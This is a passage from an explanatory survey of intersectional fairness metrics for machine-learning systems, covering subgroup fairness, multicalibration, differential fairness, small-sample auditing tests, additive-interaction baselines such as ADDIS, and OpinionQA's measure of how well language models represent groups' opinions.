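Most runs had largely settled after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. The results ranged from about 12 percent error with an unfairness of 0.025 to about 21 percent error with no unfairness that the Auditor could find. Even an unfairness of 0.025 could mean, for example, that low-crime communities in the worst subgroup made up a quarter of the data and had a false positive rate 10 percentage points above the overall rate. Removing all detectable unfairness nearly doubled the error rate, but there were many compromises in between.

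In a follow-up paper, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) asked whether gerrymandering arises when nobody intends it. They used the crime data and three more datasets, on bar exam results, students' grades and incomes. They trained classifiers to equalize false positive rates on each protected attribute separately and then ran the Auditor on them. Many of these classifiers still had substantial subgroup unfairness.

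This is good evidence that a single-axis requirement doesn't automatically protect subgroups, but weaker evidence about how well the game would work in practice. The datasets had only 396 to 2,053 records each, and the researchers measured fairness on the same records they used for training, so the improvements might not carry over to new people. The subgroups in the crime data are also made up of towns rather than people.

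### Multicalibration

A system can also fail a subgroup by treating everyone alike. Suppose that every Black man and every white woman among the lender's customers would repay a loan and nobody else would, and that a model gives every customer a 50 percent chance of repaying. An auditor who compares scores between groups will find nothing wrong, because all the scores are the same. The scores are also right on average for men, women, Black customers and white customers, but they are off by 50 points for each person.

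*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) sets a condition that this model fails. The condition builds on calibration, a standard test of predicted probabilities. In an example from *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), a hospital uses a risk score to choose patients for follow-up visits. The score is calibrated if about 30 percent of the patients who score 0.3 have the adverse outcome it predicts.

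A score can be calibrated for a whole group and still allow discrimination within it. Suppose that people in a disadvantaged community are, on average, unlikely to repay a mortgage. A bank may focus its algorithm on telling good borrowers from bad ones elsewhere, where it can make more money, and give everyone in the community the same low score. If that score equals the community's average repayment rate, it is perfectly calibrated for the community, but the members who would repay can't get a loan.

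Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a large collection. For each group S and each score v, it requires that

|average true probability of the outcome among members of S who score v − v| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. The condition may fail for up to a fraction α of each group. If the collection includes the people in the community who can repay, the bank has to score them accurately too.

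An algorithm can reach this condition by repeated correction:

1. Give everyone a score of 0.5.
2. Divide the range of scores into narrow bins. For each group in the collection, take the members whose scores fall in one bin, and skip the bin if it holds too few of them.
3. Compare these people's average score with the average outcome among people like them in the data.
4. If the two differ by more than the tolerance allows, shift all these people's scores by the difference.
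5. Repeat until no bin in any group needs a correction, then give everyone in the same bin the same score.

For the lender's customers, the checks for race and gender change nothing. Black men have an average score of 0.5 but an average outcome of 1, so the check for that group raises their scores to 1. Three more corrections make the scores right for everyone.

The groups generally overlap, so correcting the scores for one can make them less accurate for another. The process still ends, because each correction brings the scores as a whole closer to the true probabilities by at least a minimum amount. The maximum number of corrections depends on the tolerance, the width of the bins and the size of the smallest group, but not on the number of groups. The algorithm can also overfit, because it repeatedly queries the same data and bases later queries on earlier results. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues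 limit this risk by having the algorithm submit its current average each time and receive a new figure only if that average is clearly wrong.

The first of two restrictions on the groups is that each must make up some minimum share of the population, so that the data contains enough of its members. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), a paper on auditing regulated AI systems, calculates that if an auditor samples people at random, a guarantee for a group that is 1 percent of the population requires 100 times as many people as an audit of that group alone.

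An overall audit is no substitute for auditing each group, because it can miss a high failure rate in a small group. By the same paper's formula, if the permitted failure rate is 5 percent, a system can fail 40 percent of one group and 3 percent of everyone else and still pass overall, as long as the group makes up less than about 5.4 percent of users.

The other restriction is that a group must be computationally identifiable, meaning that a reasonably simple calculation on the available data can determine who belongs to it. A combination of four attributes qualifies, and so does a small decision tree. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue for this limit with an example about rain forecasts in two cities. The forecaster gives a 0.8 chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 0.2 in the other. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts match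 how often it rained. Yet the days that turned out sunny had a 0.8 chance of rain in the wetter city and only 0.2 in the drier one, and the wetter city's mayor might complain that this hurt tourism. Nobody could have picked out those days in advance, so it is unreasonable to demand accuracy on them as a group.

The same example is an argument against always requiring equal error rates, because groups that differ in risk will have different error rates even when the predictions are as good as possible. The groups in the collection also don't have to involve race, gender or any other protected attribute, so multicalibration can protect subgroups that nobody thought to list.

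Multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. Adjusting an existing model to satisfy it raises the average squared error by less than 6α, if at all, and when the adjustment changes the predictions a lot, they become more accurate. Removing the unfairness in the crime data, by contrast, led to many more errors. The results differ because multicalibration requires only correct predictions on more groups, while equalizing rates can require a system to depart from the most accurate prediction.

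Multicalibration is as hard to compute in the worst case as subgroup fairness, and it can need more data than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that when the number of groups grows as the permitted error shrinks, halving the error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary calibration. For a fixed number of groups, four times is enough. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* shows that measuring how far someone else's model is from multicalibration can be computationally harder than training a multicalibrated model from scratch, which is awkward for outside auditors.

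### When groups really differ

A system can be multicalibrated and still fail subgroup fairness. If all Black men and white women would repay a loan and no one else would, a model that scores those two groups 1 and everyone else 0 is perfectly multicalibrated. A lender that followed its scores would produce the table at the start of this section, which has the largest gaps between cells that statistical parity can measure.

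The right verdict depends on why the groups differ. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a company that predicts genetic disorders. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, and lowering their predicted risk to match everyone else's would help nobody. The company should predict accurately within each population, without relying on ancestry alone.

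Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) consider a different kind of case in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*. A university might predict applicants' grades from past students' records. Poverty, racism and bullying lower some students' grades, often most of all for students who belong to several disadvantaged groups, so an accurate prediction carries the effects of these disadvantages into the admission decision. Foulds and colleagues conclude that if potential doesn't differ much between groups, outcomes should usually be similar too.

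The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that preferential treatment may be justified where, for example, past discrimination has lowered a group's salaries. They designed multicalibration to prevent unfairness that arises in learning from data, and it does not correct unfairness already in the data. Their approach seems clearly better for predicting disease, but a well-calibrated prediction is not enough to show that a university admissions decision is fair.

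### Differential fairness

The measure that Foulds and colleagues propose, differential fairness, compares every cell directly with every other cell. A system is ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome y and every pair of cells i and j,

e^−ε ≤ P(y | cell i) / P(y | cell j) ≤ e^ε

When ε is zero, all cells have the same chance of every outcome. When ε is 0.223, the ratios between cells' chances stay between 0.8 and 1.25, which corresponds to the four-fifths rule. In the lender's case, no finite ε is large enough because some cells have no chance of approval.

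Because this definition covers every outcome, it is stricter than a comparison of acceptance rates. If a system accepts 99 percent of one cell and 96 percent of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.97, which looks harmless. But the system rejects 1 percent of the first cell and 4 percent of the second, a ratio of four, so ε is about 1.39.

The definition is modeled on differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Here a small ε means that the decision reveals little about the person's race or gender.

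Foulds and colleagues prove that if a system is ε-differentially fair across the cells, it is also ε-differentially fair on any smaller set of the attributes, including each one alone. This is because the acceptance rate for all women is an average of the rates for Black women, white women and so on, weighted by their numbers. An average always lies between the lowest and highest rates in it, so two marginals can never be further apart than the two most extreme cells. An auditor studying five two-valued attributes can therefore check just the 32 cells, and the same bound will cover the other 210 groups. The opening table shows that the reverse isn't true, since cells can differ even when the marginals are equal.

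The same reasoning applies to New York City's audits of hiring tools. If the auditor includes every cell, the lowest impact ratio in the table combining sex and race is never higher than the lowest ratio for sex alone or for race alone.

Subgroup fairness doesn't have this property, because when a group is split, each part counts for less. On COMPAS, a dataset about a tool for predicting reoffending, the subgroup fairness figure fell from 0.066 for gender alone to 0.060 for race and gender together, which made the data seem slightly fairer. The differential fairness figure for the same comparison rose from 0.93 to 1.32.

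To show how far marginals can mislead, Foulds and colleagues give an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of a population reverses in the whole. They present the numbers, adapted from a study of kidney stone treatments, as admissions to an imaginary university:

| | Gender A | Gender B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 315 of 357 (88.2%) |
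| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 247 of 343 (72.0%) |
| Both | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) | 562 of 700 (80.3%) |

Within each race, the university admits applicants of gender A at a higher rate. Overall, it admits applicants of gender B at a higher rate, because most gender B applicants belong to race 1, which has the higher admission rate. An auditor who looked only at gender would conclude that the university disadvantages gender A.

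The value of ε is 0.233 for gender, 0.867 for race and 1.511 for the cells that combine them. The last figure comes from rejections. The university rejected 25 of the 80 applicants of race 2 and gender B (31.3 percent) and 6 of the 87 of race 1 and gender A (6.9 percent), a ratio of about 4.5. As the theorem requires, the values for race and gender are both smaller than the value for the cells. But the theorem limits only the size of a marginal difference, so the difference can still point in the wrong direction.

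Part of the gap might have an innocent explanation, such as applicants from different groups applying to departments that are more or less selective. One version of the measure accounts for this by calculating ε separately in each department and taking the worst value. Another subtracts the ε of the training data from the ε of the trained system, to measure only the unfairness that the system adds.

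Foulds and colleagues also trained neural networks with a penalty on ε. When predicting who had a high income from US census data, an ordinary network had an ε of 1.65, which was 0.27 more than the data's. The penalty reduced ε to 0.43 and accuracy from 83.9 to 81.1 percent. These ε values were calculated from the network's predicted probabilities. When ε was calculated from its yes-or-no predictions, it fell only from 2.12 to 1.60, so one cell could still be about five times as likely as another to get one of the two predictions. On COMPAS, the penalty reduced ε substantially by either measure.

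The basic definition compares outcomes and needs no true labels. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019) extends it to true and false positive rates, which do need them, and proves that protecting the cells still protects the marginals. The paper also finds that estimates of ε can be unstable when some cells are small. ε is vulnerable to this because it depends entirely on the two most extreme cells. If a cell has ten people and the system happens to accept none of them, ε is infinite. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to each count, but the result then depends partly on the constant.

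All of these metrics require someone to decide which groups to consider. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, warn that a metric limited to subgroups that are easy to compute may contribute to the gerrymandering it was meant to prevent. They recommend involving more of the affected people in the choice. The table compares the metrics on this point and two others, including whether they need true labels, which questions about values usually lack.

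| | Subgroup fairness | Multicalibration | Differential fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups covered | All that a chosen class of rules can define from protected attributes | All that a chosen class of calculations can identify from any available data, above a minimum size | Every cell, and therefore every marginal |
| Small groups | Count in proportion to their size, so even a large gap may pass | No guarantee below the minimum size, and the same tolerance as other groups above it | Same limit as large groups, but unreliable estimates |
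| True labels | Not needed for acceptance rates, needed for false positive rates | Needed | Not needed in the basic version, needed in the extension by Morina and colleagues |

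## How can an audit tell an intersectional effect from chance or simple addition?

An auditor may find that a system treats Black women much worse than everyone else. Before calling this an intersectional effect, the auditor has to rule out two other explanations. The audit may include so few Black women that the result is due to chance, or the result may be real but no larger than the separate effects of race and sex added together. More data makes it easier to rule out chance, but the auditor still needs another basis for choosing which baseline to compare the result with.

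### Small cells

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count the intersectional groups that a European audit might have to cover. Three attributes with two values each, three gender values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities make 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups, without counting age. If an auditor tested 10,000 people spread evenly across these groups, each would have about four.

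People are spread very unevenly across intersectional groups. In a US census dataset that Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) use in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, the smaller of the two gender groups has 9,216 people. When they also divide people by nationality, the smallest group has 963 people, and when they add race, it has 5.

Suppose a system is right about 70 percent of the people in some cell. The usual 90 percent confidence interval for its true accuracy there is

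m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m) / n)

where m is the measured accuracy and n is the number of people. For a cell of 1,000 people, the interval runs from 68 to 72 percent. For a cell of 20, it runs from 53 to 87 percent, so 14 right answers out of 20 could come from a system that is barely better than a coin toss or from quite a good one. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many people. The formula also breaks down at the extremes. If the system is right about all 20 people, the interval runs from 100 percent to 100 percent, as if 20 people were enough for certainty.

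Comparing two groups takes even more data, especially for error rates, because each error rate uses only people with the same true outcome. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, estimates that an auditor needs about 8,000 patients per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 5 percentage points. None of the 78 groups in its benchmark was that large. The median group had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

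### Three requirements for a metric

An auditor could respond by giving small groups less weight. Kearns and colleagues do this in their definition of subgroup fairness, which multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues think this is a mistake and propose three requirements that any metric for small groups should meet.

**Minimal justice** means that the standard of fairness must not be lower for some groups than for others, least of all for groups with a history of discrimination. Weighting gaps by group size violates this because it permits a gap ten times larger for a group one-tenth the size of another.

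The weight allows for the unreliable rates of small groups, but it discounts their gaps even when the evidence is strong. In a dataset of ten million people, a group that makes up 0.5 percent has 50,000 members, enough to measure its error rate almost exactly. Yet a limit of 0.01 on the weighted gap would permit any gap for this group, because even the largest possible gap, 1, becomes 0.005 after weighting.

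**Consistent conceptualization** means that a metric should express one idea of fairness and apply it without exceptions. For most metrics, that idea is equality. Differential fairness, which compares every cell with every other, applies it consistently. According to Himmelreich and colleagues, a definition by Molina and Loiseau is inconsistent because it allows severe discrimination as long as it affects few enough people.

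**Incentive compatibility** means that nobody should be able to improve a system's score by collecting less data or by making predictions they know are wrong. Statistical parity fails the second condition because a lender can equalize approval rates by rejecting people it knows would repay.

Weighting by size can fail on the first. Suppose a system is 85 percent accurate overall but only 15 percent accurate for a group that makes up 1 percent of the data. The weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the developer gathers more data on this group until it makes up 20 percent, the weighted gap becomes 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and a system that passed at a limit of 0.01 now fails badly. (The paper prints this figure as 0.014, which makes the effect look much weaker than it is. Strictly, overall accuracy would also fall as the group's share grew, which brings the figure to about 0.11.)

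Himmelreich and colleagues checked this on four real datasets. The weighted gap usually rose as they kept more of a small group's records, but it stayed flat or fell as they kept more of everyone's. An auditor could avoid the problem by weighting each group by its share of the actual population instead of its share of the data. But a small minority's weight would then stay small however much data anyone collected, so this fix does nothing for minimal justice.

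### The optimist and the pessimist

The alternative that Himmelreich and colleagues sketch starts from a minimum standard, such as 70 percent accuracy, that is the same for every group. An optimist presumes that the system meets the standard and declares it unfair only if some group's whole confidence interval lies below 70 percent. A pessimist presumes that the system falls short and declares it fair only if every group's whole interval lies above 70 percent. By their formula, the two tests work out as follows:

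| People in the cell | Optimist declares the system unfair if it is right about | Pessimist accepts the cell if the system is right about |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 or fewer | 17 or more |
| 1,000 | 675 or fewer | 724 or more |

The optimist and the pessimist nearly agree about the large cell. In the small cell, if the system gets 11 to 16 answers right, the optimist can't conclude that it fails the standard, and the pessimist can't conclude that it meets it. Both cells are held to the same standard and differ only in the amount of evidence, so the tests satisfy minimal justice. Which presumption is better depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For software that helps to diagnose cancer, the pessimist's seems right.

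These tests also redefine fairness as working well enough for every group, rather than equally well. A system that was 95 percent accurate for men and 75 percent accurate for women would pass a 70 percent standard, though many people would still call it unfair.

If all 2,592 groups exactly met the standard, the optimist's test would still wrongly fail about 130 of them, because each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. A common correction, which Himmelreich and colleagues describe but don't apply, divides that 5 percent by the number of groups. A group of 20 would then fail the optimist's test only if the system was wrong about at least 15 of its members. The pessimist's test needs no correction, because one lucky group is not enough for a system to pass. But with thousands of small groups, even an excellent system will almost certainly fail the pessimist's test, because it will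 do badly on some group by chance.

The tests can also produce scores. The optimist's score is the lowest upper end of any group's interval, and the pessimist's is the lowest lower end. Himmelreich and colleagues calculated both on 18 standard datasets and found that the pessimist's score depended on a group of 12 people or fewer in six of them. In one, it depended on a single person and gave an impossible accuracy of minus 11 percent. The optimist's score never depended on a group smaller than 27.

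The optimist also has a reason not to collect more data, since it might prove that a system does badly for some group. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that their optimist's test may fail incentive compatibility for this reason. In their experiments, the score mostly rose as they added data on the worst-off group, because the models learned to predict that group better. This is weak reassurance, because they measured accuracy partly on people whose data they had used to train the models.

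### Tests that adapt to the size of a group

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares a subgroup's approval rate with everyone else's and chooses the method according to how much data there is. If the system approved at least 30 people and rejected at least 30, both inside the subgroup and outside it, the paper uses an ordinary confidence interval for the difference between the two rates. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian method, which starts by treating every possible combination of rates as equally likely and updates this on the actual counts. The method then draws many pairs of rates from the updated distribution and takes the range that holds the middle 95 percent of their differences. With either method, the paper reports a violation only if the range excludes zero.

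The Bayesian method avoids the false certainty that the simple formula gives when everyone in a cell has the same result. It also shows when a group is too small for an audit to detect a disadvantage. If a system rejects 30 percent of people overall, it has to reject at least six members of a ten-person subgroup before the test finds a disadvantage. That minimum rises to eight if the overall rejection rate is 40 percent, and to nine if it is 50 percent. If the overall rate is 90 percent, the system could reject every member of a group of 34 and the test would still find nothing. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) calls the range of group sizes where this happens a "no-power zone", and no result in that zone can count as evidence that a system is fair.

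Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with the common practice of flagging any gap above 10 percentage points. They randomly split COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending, 20 times. For one small subgroup, the fixed threshold flagged a violation in about half of the splits, while their test found none in any split. On census data, the threshold missed a large group's gap, which was under 10 points but far too consistent to be due to chance.

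*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns this kind of test into a score called significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. A 20-point gap scores 12 if its interval runs from 12 to 28, but zero if the interval runs from −5 to 45. Developers can use the score to rank systems, and the paper also describes a training method that mainly corrects gaps supported by strong evidence. The score has the same weakness as the optimist's test, since collecting less data on a badly treated group widens the interval and lowers the score.

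An audit can also estimate a small cell's rate partly from larger groups. Foulds and colleagues predict each cell's rate from the separate effects of its attributes, then adjust that prediction only as far as the cell's own data justifies. On the census data, this method predicted outcomes better than raw counts did, and its advantage was larger when they used only a tenth of the training data.

This makes estimates steadier, but when a cell has very little data, its estimate stays close to what simple addition predicts. If indigenous women born abroad face a harm specific to them, and the data includes only five of them, the method will mostly miss it. So an auditor can't rely on such an estimate to test whether a harm exceeds what addition predicts. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) accepts that some subgroups have too little data for a reliable evaluation,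 and argues that auditors should still evaluate all the others.

### When separate effects add up

Many audits of language models call a result intersectional if a combination of attributes fares worse than each attribute alone. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows that this criterion is too easy to meet. Suppose a model rates people's anxiety and depression from short descriptions. Compared with a Hindu man, it rates a woman 3 points higher on anxiety and a Muslim 4 points higher on depression. If the two effects simply add, it rates a Muslim woman 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression. Her total distance from the Hindu man is then √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, compared with 3 for the woman and 4 for the Muslim. The criterion would call this result intersectional, even though the combination has no effect beyond the sum of the two separate ones.

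The same criterion can miss a real effect. Suppose the model instead rates a Muslim 4 points lower on anxiety. Addition now puts a Muslim woman 1 point below the Hindu man. If the model rates her 2.5 points below him, something specific to Muslim women has lowered the rating by another 1.5 points. But 2.5 is less than both 3 and 4, so this effect doesn't meet the criterion.

The remedy is to compare a cell with an additive baseline, the result it would have if the separate effects of its attributes simply added up. The part that this baseline doesn't predict is the interaction. With two attributes that have two values each,

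interaction = (result with both) − (result with the first only) − (result with the second only) + (result with neither)

The *Gender Shades* figures pass this test. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 0.0 percent of lighter-skinned men, 1.7 percent of lighter-skinned women and 6.0 percent of darker-skinned men. If the effects of gender and skin type simply added, the error rate for darker-skinned women would be 7.7 percent. It was 20.8 percent, so the interaction is 13.1 percentage points. The 90 percent confidence interval is about 8 to 18 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The interaction is about 16 points for IBM and 29 for Face++.

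Whether an audit finds an interaction can depend on the scale it uses. Suppose a system is wrong about 2 percent of people with neither attribute, 4 percent with only the first and 6 percent with only the second. If the effects add, the error rate for people with both should be 8 percent. If they multiply, it should be 12 percent, because the first attribute doubles the rate and the second triples it. An actual rate of 10 percent would be higher than the additive prediction but lower than the multiplicative one. Percentage points are usually the better scale for harm because they show how many more people the system fails, but an auditor should choose the scale before seeing the results.

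### The *LLM GerryMandering* audit

Rahul and colleagues built a test around the additive baseline, which they call the Additive Intersectional Screen, or ADDIS. It works like this:

1. Fit a regression that gives every value of every attribute its own effect and gives no effect to combinations. The prediction for a cell is the sum of its effects.
2. Measure the distance between the cell's average answers and this prediction.
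3. Create 2,000 comparison datasets with no interactions. To do this, keep the predicted answers for each description and flip the sign of the unexplained remainder at random. An interaction pushes the remainders in a cell in the same direction, so random flips cancel it out, while the separate effects stay as they were.
4. Adjust each distance for the size of the cell. Flag a cell only if it stands out more than the most extreme cell does in 95 percent of the comparison datasets.

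Step 4 keeps the chance of any false alarm across the search near 5 percent. Earlier audits often made comparison datasets by shuffling identities among the descriptions. This removes the separate effects of gender and religion along with any interaction, so a cell where identity matters at all tends to look significant, even if the two effects simply add.

To compare the methods, Rahul and colleagues made 150 synthetic datasets from three models' real answers. They kept each attribute's separate effect and removed every interaction, so any flag among the 738 cells was a false positive. They then added interactions of known size and counted how many each method found.

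| Method | False flags per dataset | Added interactions found |
|---|---|---|
| Usual criterion with shuffled identities | 66.1 | 48% |
| Usual criterion with the comparison datasets from step 3 | 0.03 | 32% |
| ADDIS | 0.09 | 84% |

The usual criterion with shuffled identities raised false flags in every dataset. Better comparison datasets fix this but still leave most of the real interactions undetected, because the criterion measures distance from the average instead of from the additive prediction. It detects an interaction well when the interaction pushes a cell further in the direction it was already going, and poorly otherwise. Rahul and colleagues point out that the test somewhat favored ADDIS, because the added interactions copied a pattern ADDIS had found in real answers. The difference in false flags doesn't depend on that choice.

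The audit used 10,000 descriptions of imaginary Indian people in everyday scenes, such as a queue at a public office. The people varied in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste. Models read each description and rated the person on 82 questionnaire items about personality, empathy, anxiety and depression. Across 13 open models, the usual criterion flagged an average of 52 of the 738 cells (7.1 percent), and ADDIS flagged an average of 22 (3.0 percent).

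For each model, only about nine of the 22 cells that ADDIS flagged were also among the 52 flagged by the usual criterion. The usual criterion therefore flagged about 43 cells that ADDIS did not, and missed about 13 that ADDIS did. An auditor who relied on it would have been wrong about which groups to look at, as well as how many.

Combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation made up less than 2 percent of the cells but a third of the flags. The models rated queer transgender people as more extraverted and less anxious than adding the separate effects of the two labels would predict. The effect on any one trait was small. A typical model rated their anxiety 0.28 points lower on a scale from 0 to 21.

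The direction of these effects is uncertain. When Rahul and colleagues reworded the prompts, the main combinations still interacted in most models, but the drop in anxiety weakened or disappeared in most of them. Only about half of the flagged cells reappeared with new descriptions. The false alarm rate is higher for questionnaires than for continuous data, because rounding creates interactions. If an answer of 2.2 rises by 0.2 for each of two attributes, either one alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, while both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. On rounded data, ADDIS raised a false flag in 20 percent of datasets, or 40 percent if flags caused by rounding count as false. The other published methods raised false flags in at least 73 percent.

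The main audit had too few descriptions to measure the effects of caste well. It left out 47 cells that combined caste and class because each had fewer than 50 descriptions, and the other caste cells were also too small. Rahul and colleagues therefore ran a separate test of one combination, poor Dalits. They wrote four versions of the same description that differed only in whether the person was Brahmin or Dalit and rich or poor. In 12 of the 13 models, the interaction between caste and class was larger than one they measured for comparison between two minor changes of age and class. Because the people described are imaginary, an auditor can write as many descriptions as the test needs, but finding out what poor Dalits actually think requires asking real people.

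The audit measures models' assumptions about people, not the harm those assumptions cause. Rating someone as less anxious may do no harm in a chat about travel but a great deal in a medical consultation. The attributes varied almost independently, so the descriptions don't reflect how common each combination is in India, and some are contradictory, such as a man described as lesbian.

### The same confusion in classifier metrics

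Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, looked for this problem in classifier metrics, including subgroup fairness and a form of differential fairness. They distinguish multiple discrimination, where separate effects add up, from intersectional discrimination, where the harm comes only from the combination of attributes, and compounded discrimination, which mixes the two. They simulated 10,000 loan decisions for each kind and for two comparison cases, one with bias on a single attribute and one with no bias.

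All the metrics Kanubala and Valera applied to these decisions were near zero when there was no bias. Scores were higher on the additive dataset than on the intersectional one, and they conclude that the metrics are more sensitive to additive bias. That conclusion is shaky, because they drew each dataset only once and did not make the total harm equal in the two cases. Their finding that scores rose when they strengthened either the separate effects or the interaction is more secure. It means an auditor can't tell from a high score which kind of discrimination produced it.

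Defining purely intersectional discrimination as cases where neither attribute has any effect on average is too narrow. Suppose a lender rejects 40 percent of Black women and nobody else, and the four groups by race and sex are equal in size. The lender clearly discriminates against Black women, but the definition excludes this case. The rejection rate is 20 percent for women and zero for men, so sex has an effect on average, and so does race. The definition is met only when the differences cancel out, as when a lender rejects every Black woman and every white man and nobody else.

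This example also shows that there is more than one additive baseline. If white men are the baseline, addition predicts no rejections for Black women, because white women and Black men have none, so all 40 points are interaction. ADDIS uses averages instead. Women and Black applicants each have an average rejection rate of 20 percent, and the overall rate is 10 percent, so it predicts 20 + 20 − 10 = 30 percent for Black women and the interaction is only 10 points. The other three cells also miss their predictions by 10 points each, although the lender treated everyone in them alike. An audit can therefore flag one cell because of a disparity in another. When Rahul and colleagues added the cell for queer transgender people to their baseline, the cell for queer men stayed significant in only 4 of the 12 models that had flagged it.

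### Which baseline fits which claim

An additive double burden is still an injustice. Suppose hiring software advances 60 percent of white men, 51 percent of white women, 51 percent of Black men and 42 percent of Black women. The interaction is zero, since white women and Black men are each 9 points below white men and Black women are 18 points below. Black women still do worse than anyone else, and they have a legitimate complaint even though the software adds no extra penalty for being both Black and female.

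A single-axis audit could miss this burden too. If the four cells are equal in size, the impact ratio is 0.84 for both women and Black applicants, which passes the four-fifths rule of thumb, but 0.70 for Black women, which does not. Two penalties that are each small enough to pass can add up to one that is too large, so auditors have to examine each cell even if the effects of race and gender don't interact.

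The difference also matters in law. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) compares two ways of finding people who have suffered discrimination. One runs a separate test for each attribute and counts the people whom both tests identify. The other, which found more cases, runs a single test on the combination. Alvarez and Ruggieri suspect that people tend to dismiss intersectional discrimination as a special case of multiple discrimination because both involve the same groups. A court that required claimants to prove each kind of discrimination separately would turn away some people whom the combined test would identify.

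Crenshaw's account covers both additive and non-additive harms. Rahul and colleagues describe their additive test as a working definition rather than the theory's own, and they warn that a cell may still contain harm even if it isn't flagged.

The right baseline depends on the claim. To show that a system treats Black women worse than others, the auditor should compare their results with those of the best-treated group. To show that the system fails them, the auditor should compare their results with a fixed standard. Both claims require ruling out chance, but neither depends on whether the harm is additive. The auditor needs the additive baseline for the stronger claim that Black women face a harm that the auditor could not predict from separate figures for women and Black people.

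Whether that stronger claim holds also affects the remedy. If the hiring software stopped penalizing women and stopped penalizing Black applicants, the double burden in the example would disappear without anyone considering Black women in particular. Microsoft could not have fixed its classifier that way. If it had removed the 1.7 points of extra error for lighter-skinned women and the 6.0 points for darker-skinned men, and had lowered the rate for darker-skinned women by both amounts, the classifier would still have misclassified about 13 percent of darker-skinned women while making no errors on the other groups.

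## Which fairness metrics still apply when there is no correct answer?

*Gender Shades* checked classifiers against the gender labels on its portraits, but a question such as "How much do you worry about gun violence?" has no correct answer. Audits of values therefore compare a model's answers with people's answers, and a model can get a perfect score on some fairness metrics even if its answers reflect none of the disagreement among those people.

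### How OpinionQA scores a model

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used public opinion polls to make this comparison. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans and the answers that 60 demographic groups gave. They measure a model's representativeness, meaning how closely its distribution of answers matches that of a population or group, in five steps:

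1. Show the model a question with its options, and record the probability it gives to each option.
2. Leave out "refused" and rescale the other probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. Work out what share of the group chose each option, using the survey's weights to correct for sampling bias.
4. Number the options in order and calculate the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. This is the least work it takes to turn one into the other, where moving 10 percent of the answers by one option costs 0.1.
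5. Turn the distance into a score and average it over all the questions:

representativeness = average of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

Here W is the distance and N is the number of options. The score is 1 if the distributions are identical. It is 0 if everyone in the group picks one end of the scale and the model always picks the other.

Suppose a group and a model answer a question like this:

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all |
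|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% |

The distance, W, is the sum of the gaps between the running totals. The totals are 0.4 and 0.1 after the first option, 0.7 and 0.4 after the second, and 0.9 and 0.8 after the third. The gaps are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, so W is 0.7 and the score is 1 − 0.7/3, or about 0.77.

Santurkar and colleagues chose this distance because it accounts for the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" scores 0.67 and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0. Many other measures would give the two models the same score. If the options have no order, an auditor needs one of those other measures.

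A score of 0.77 is lower than the 0.83 a model would get with the same group by giving each of the four options a probability of 25 percent. Those answers would carry no information about the group, so scores need a human comparison. Santurkar and colleagues provide one by calculating how well groups of people, such as Democrats and Republicans, match each other.

The score also depends on how the researcher gets a distribution out of the model. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) applied OpinionQA's measure to 15 models using several methods. On a survey about science and health, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 scored 89 percent when they asked it to state the percentage for each answer, but 60 percent when they asked it for a single answer five times and counted the results. OLMo 2 7B, a small model, scored higher with counted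 answers (68 percent) than with stated percentages (60 percent).

*Speak vs. Know* (2026) explains the gap by distinguishing what a model knows about opinion from how it behaves. The percentages a model states are closer to the distribution of human opinion, while the probabilities it gives to the options reflect what it would answer. The two can disagree even about the most likely answer. The model's own answers seem to be better evidence of whose values it reflects, because a model can know a group's opinions without sharing them.

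### Two replacements for the true label

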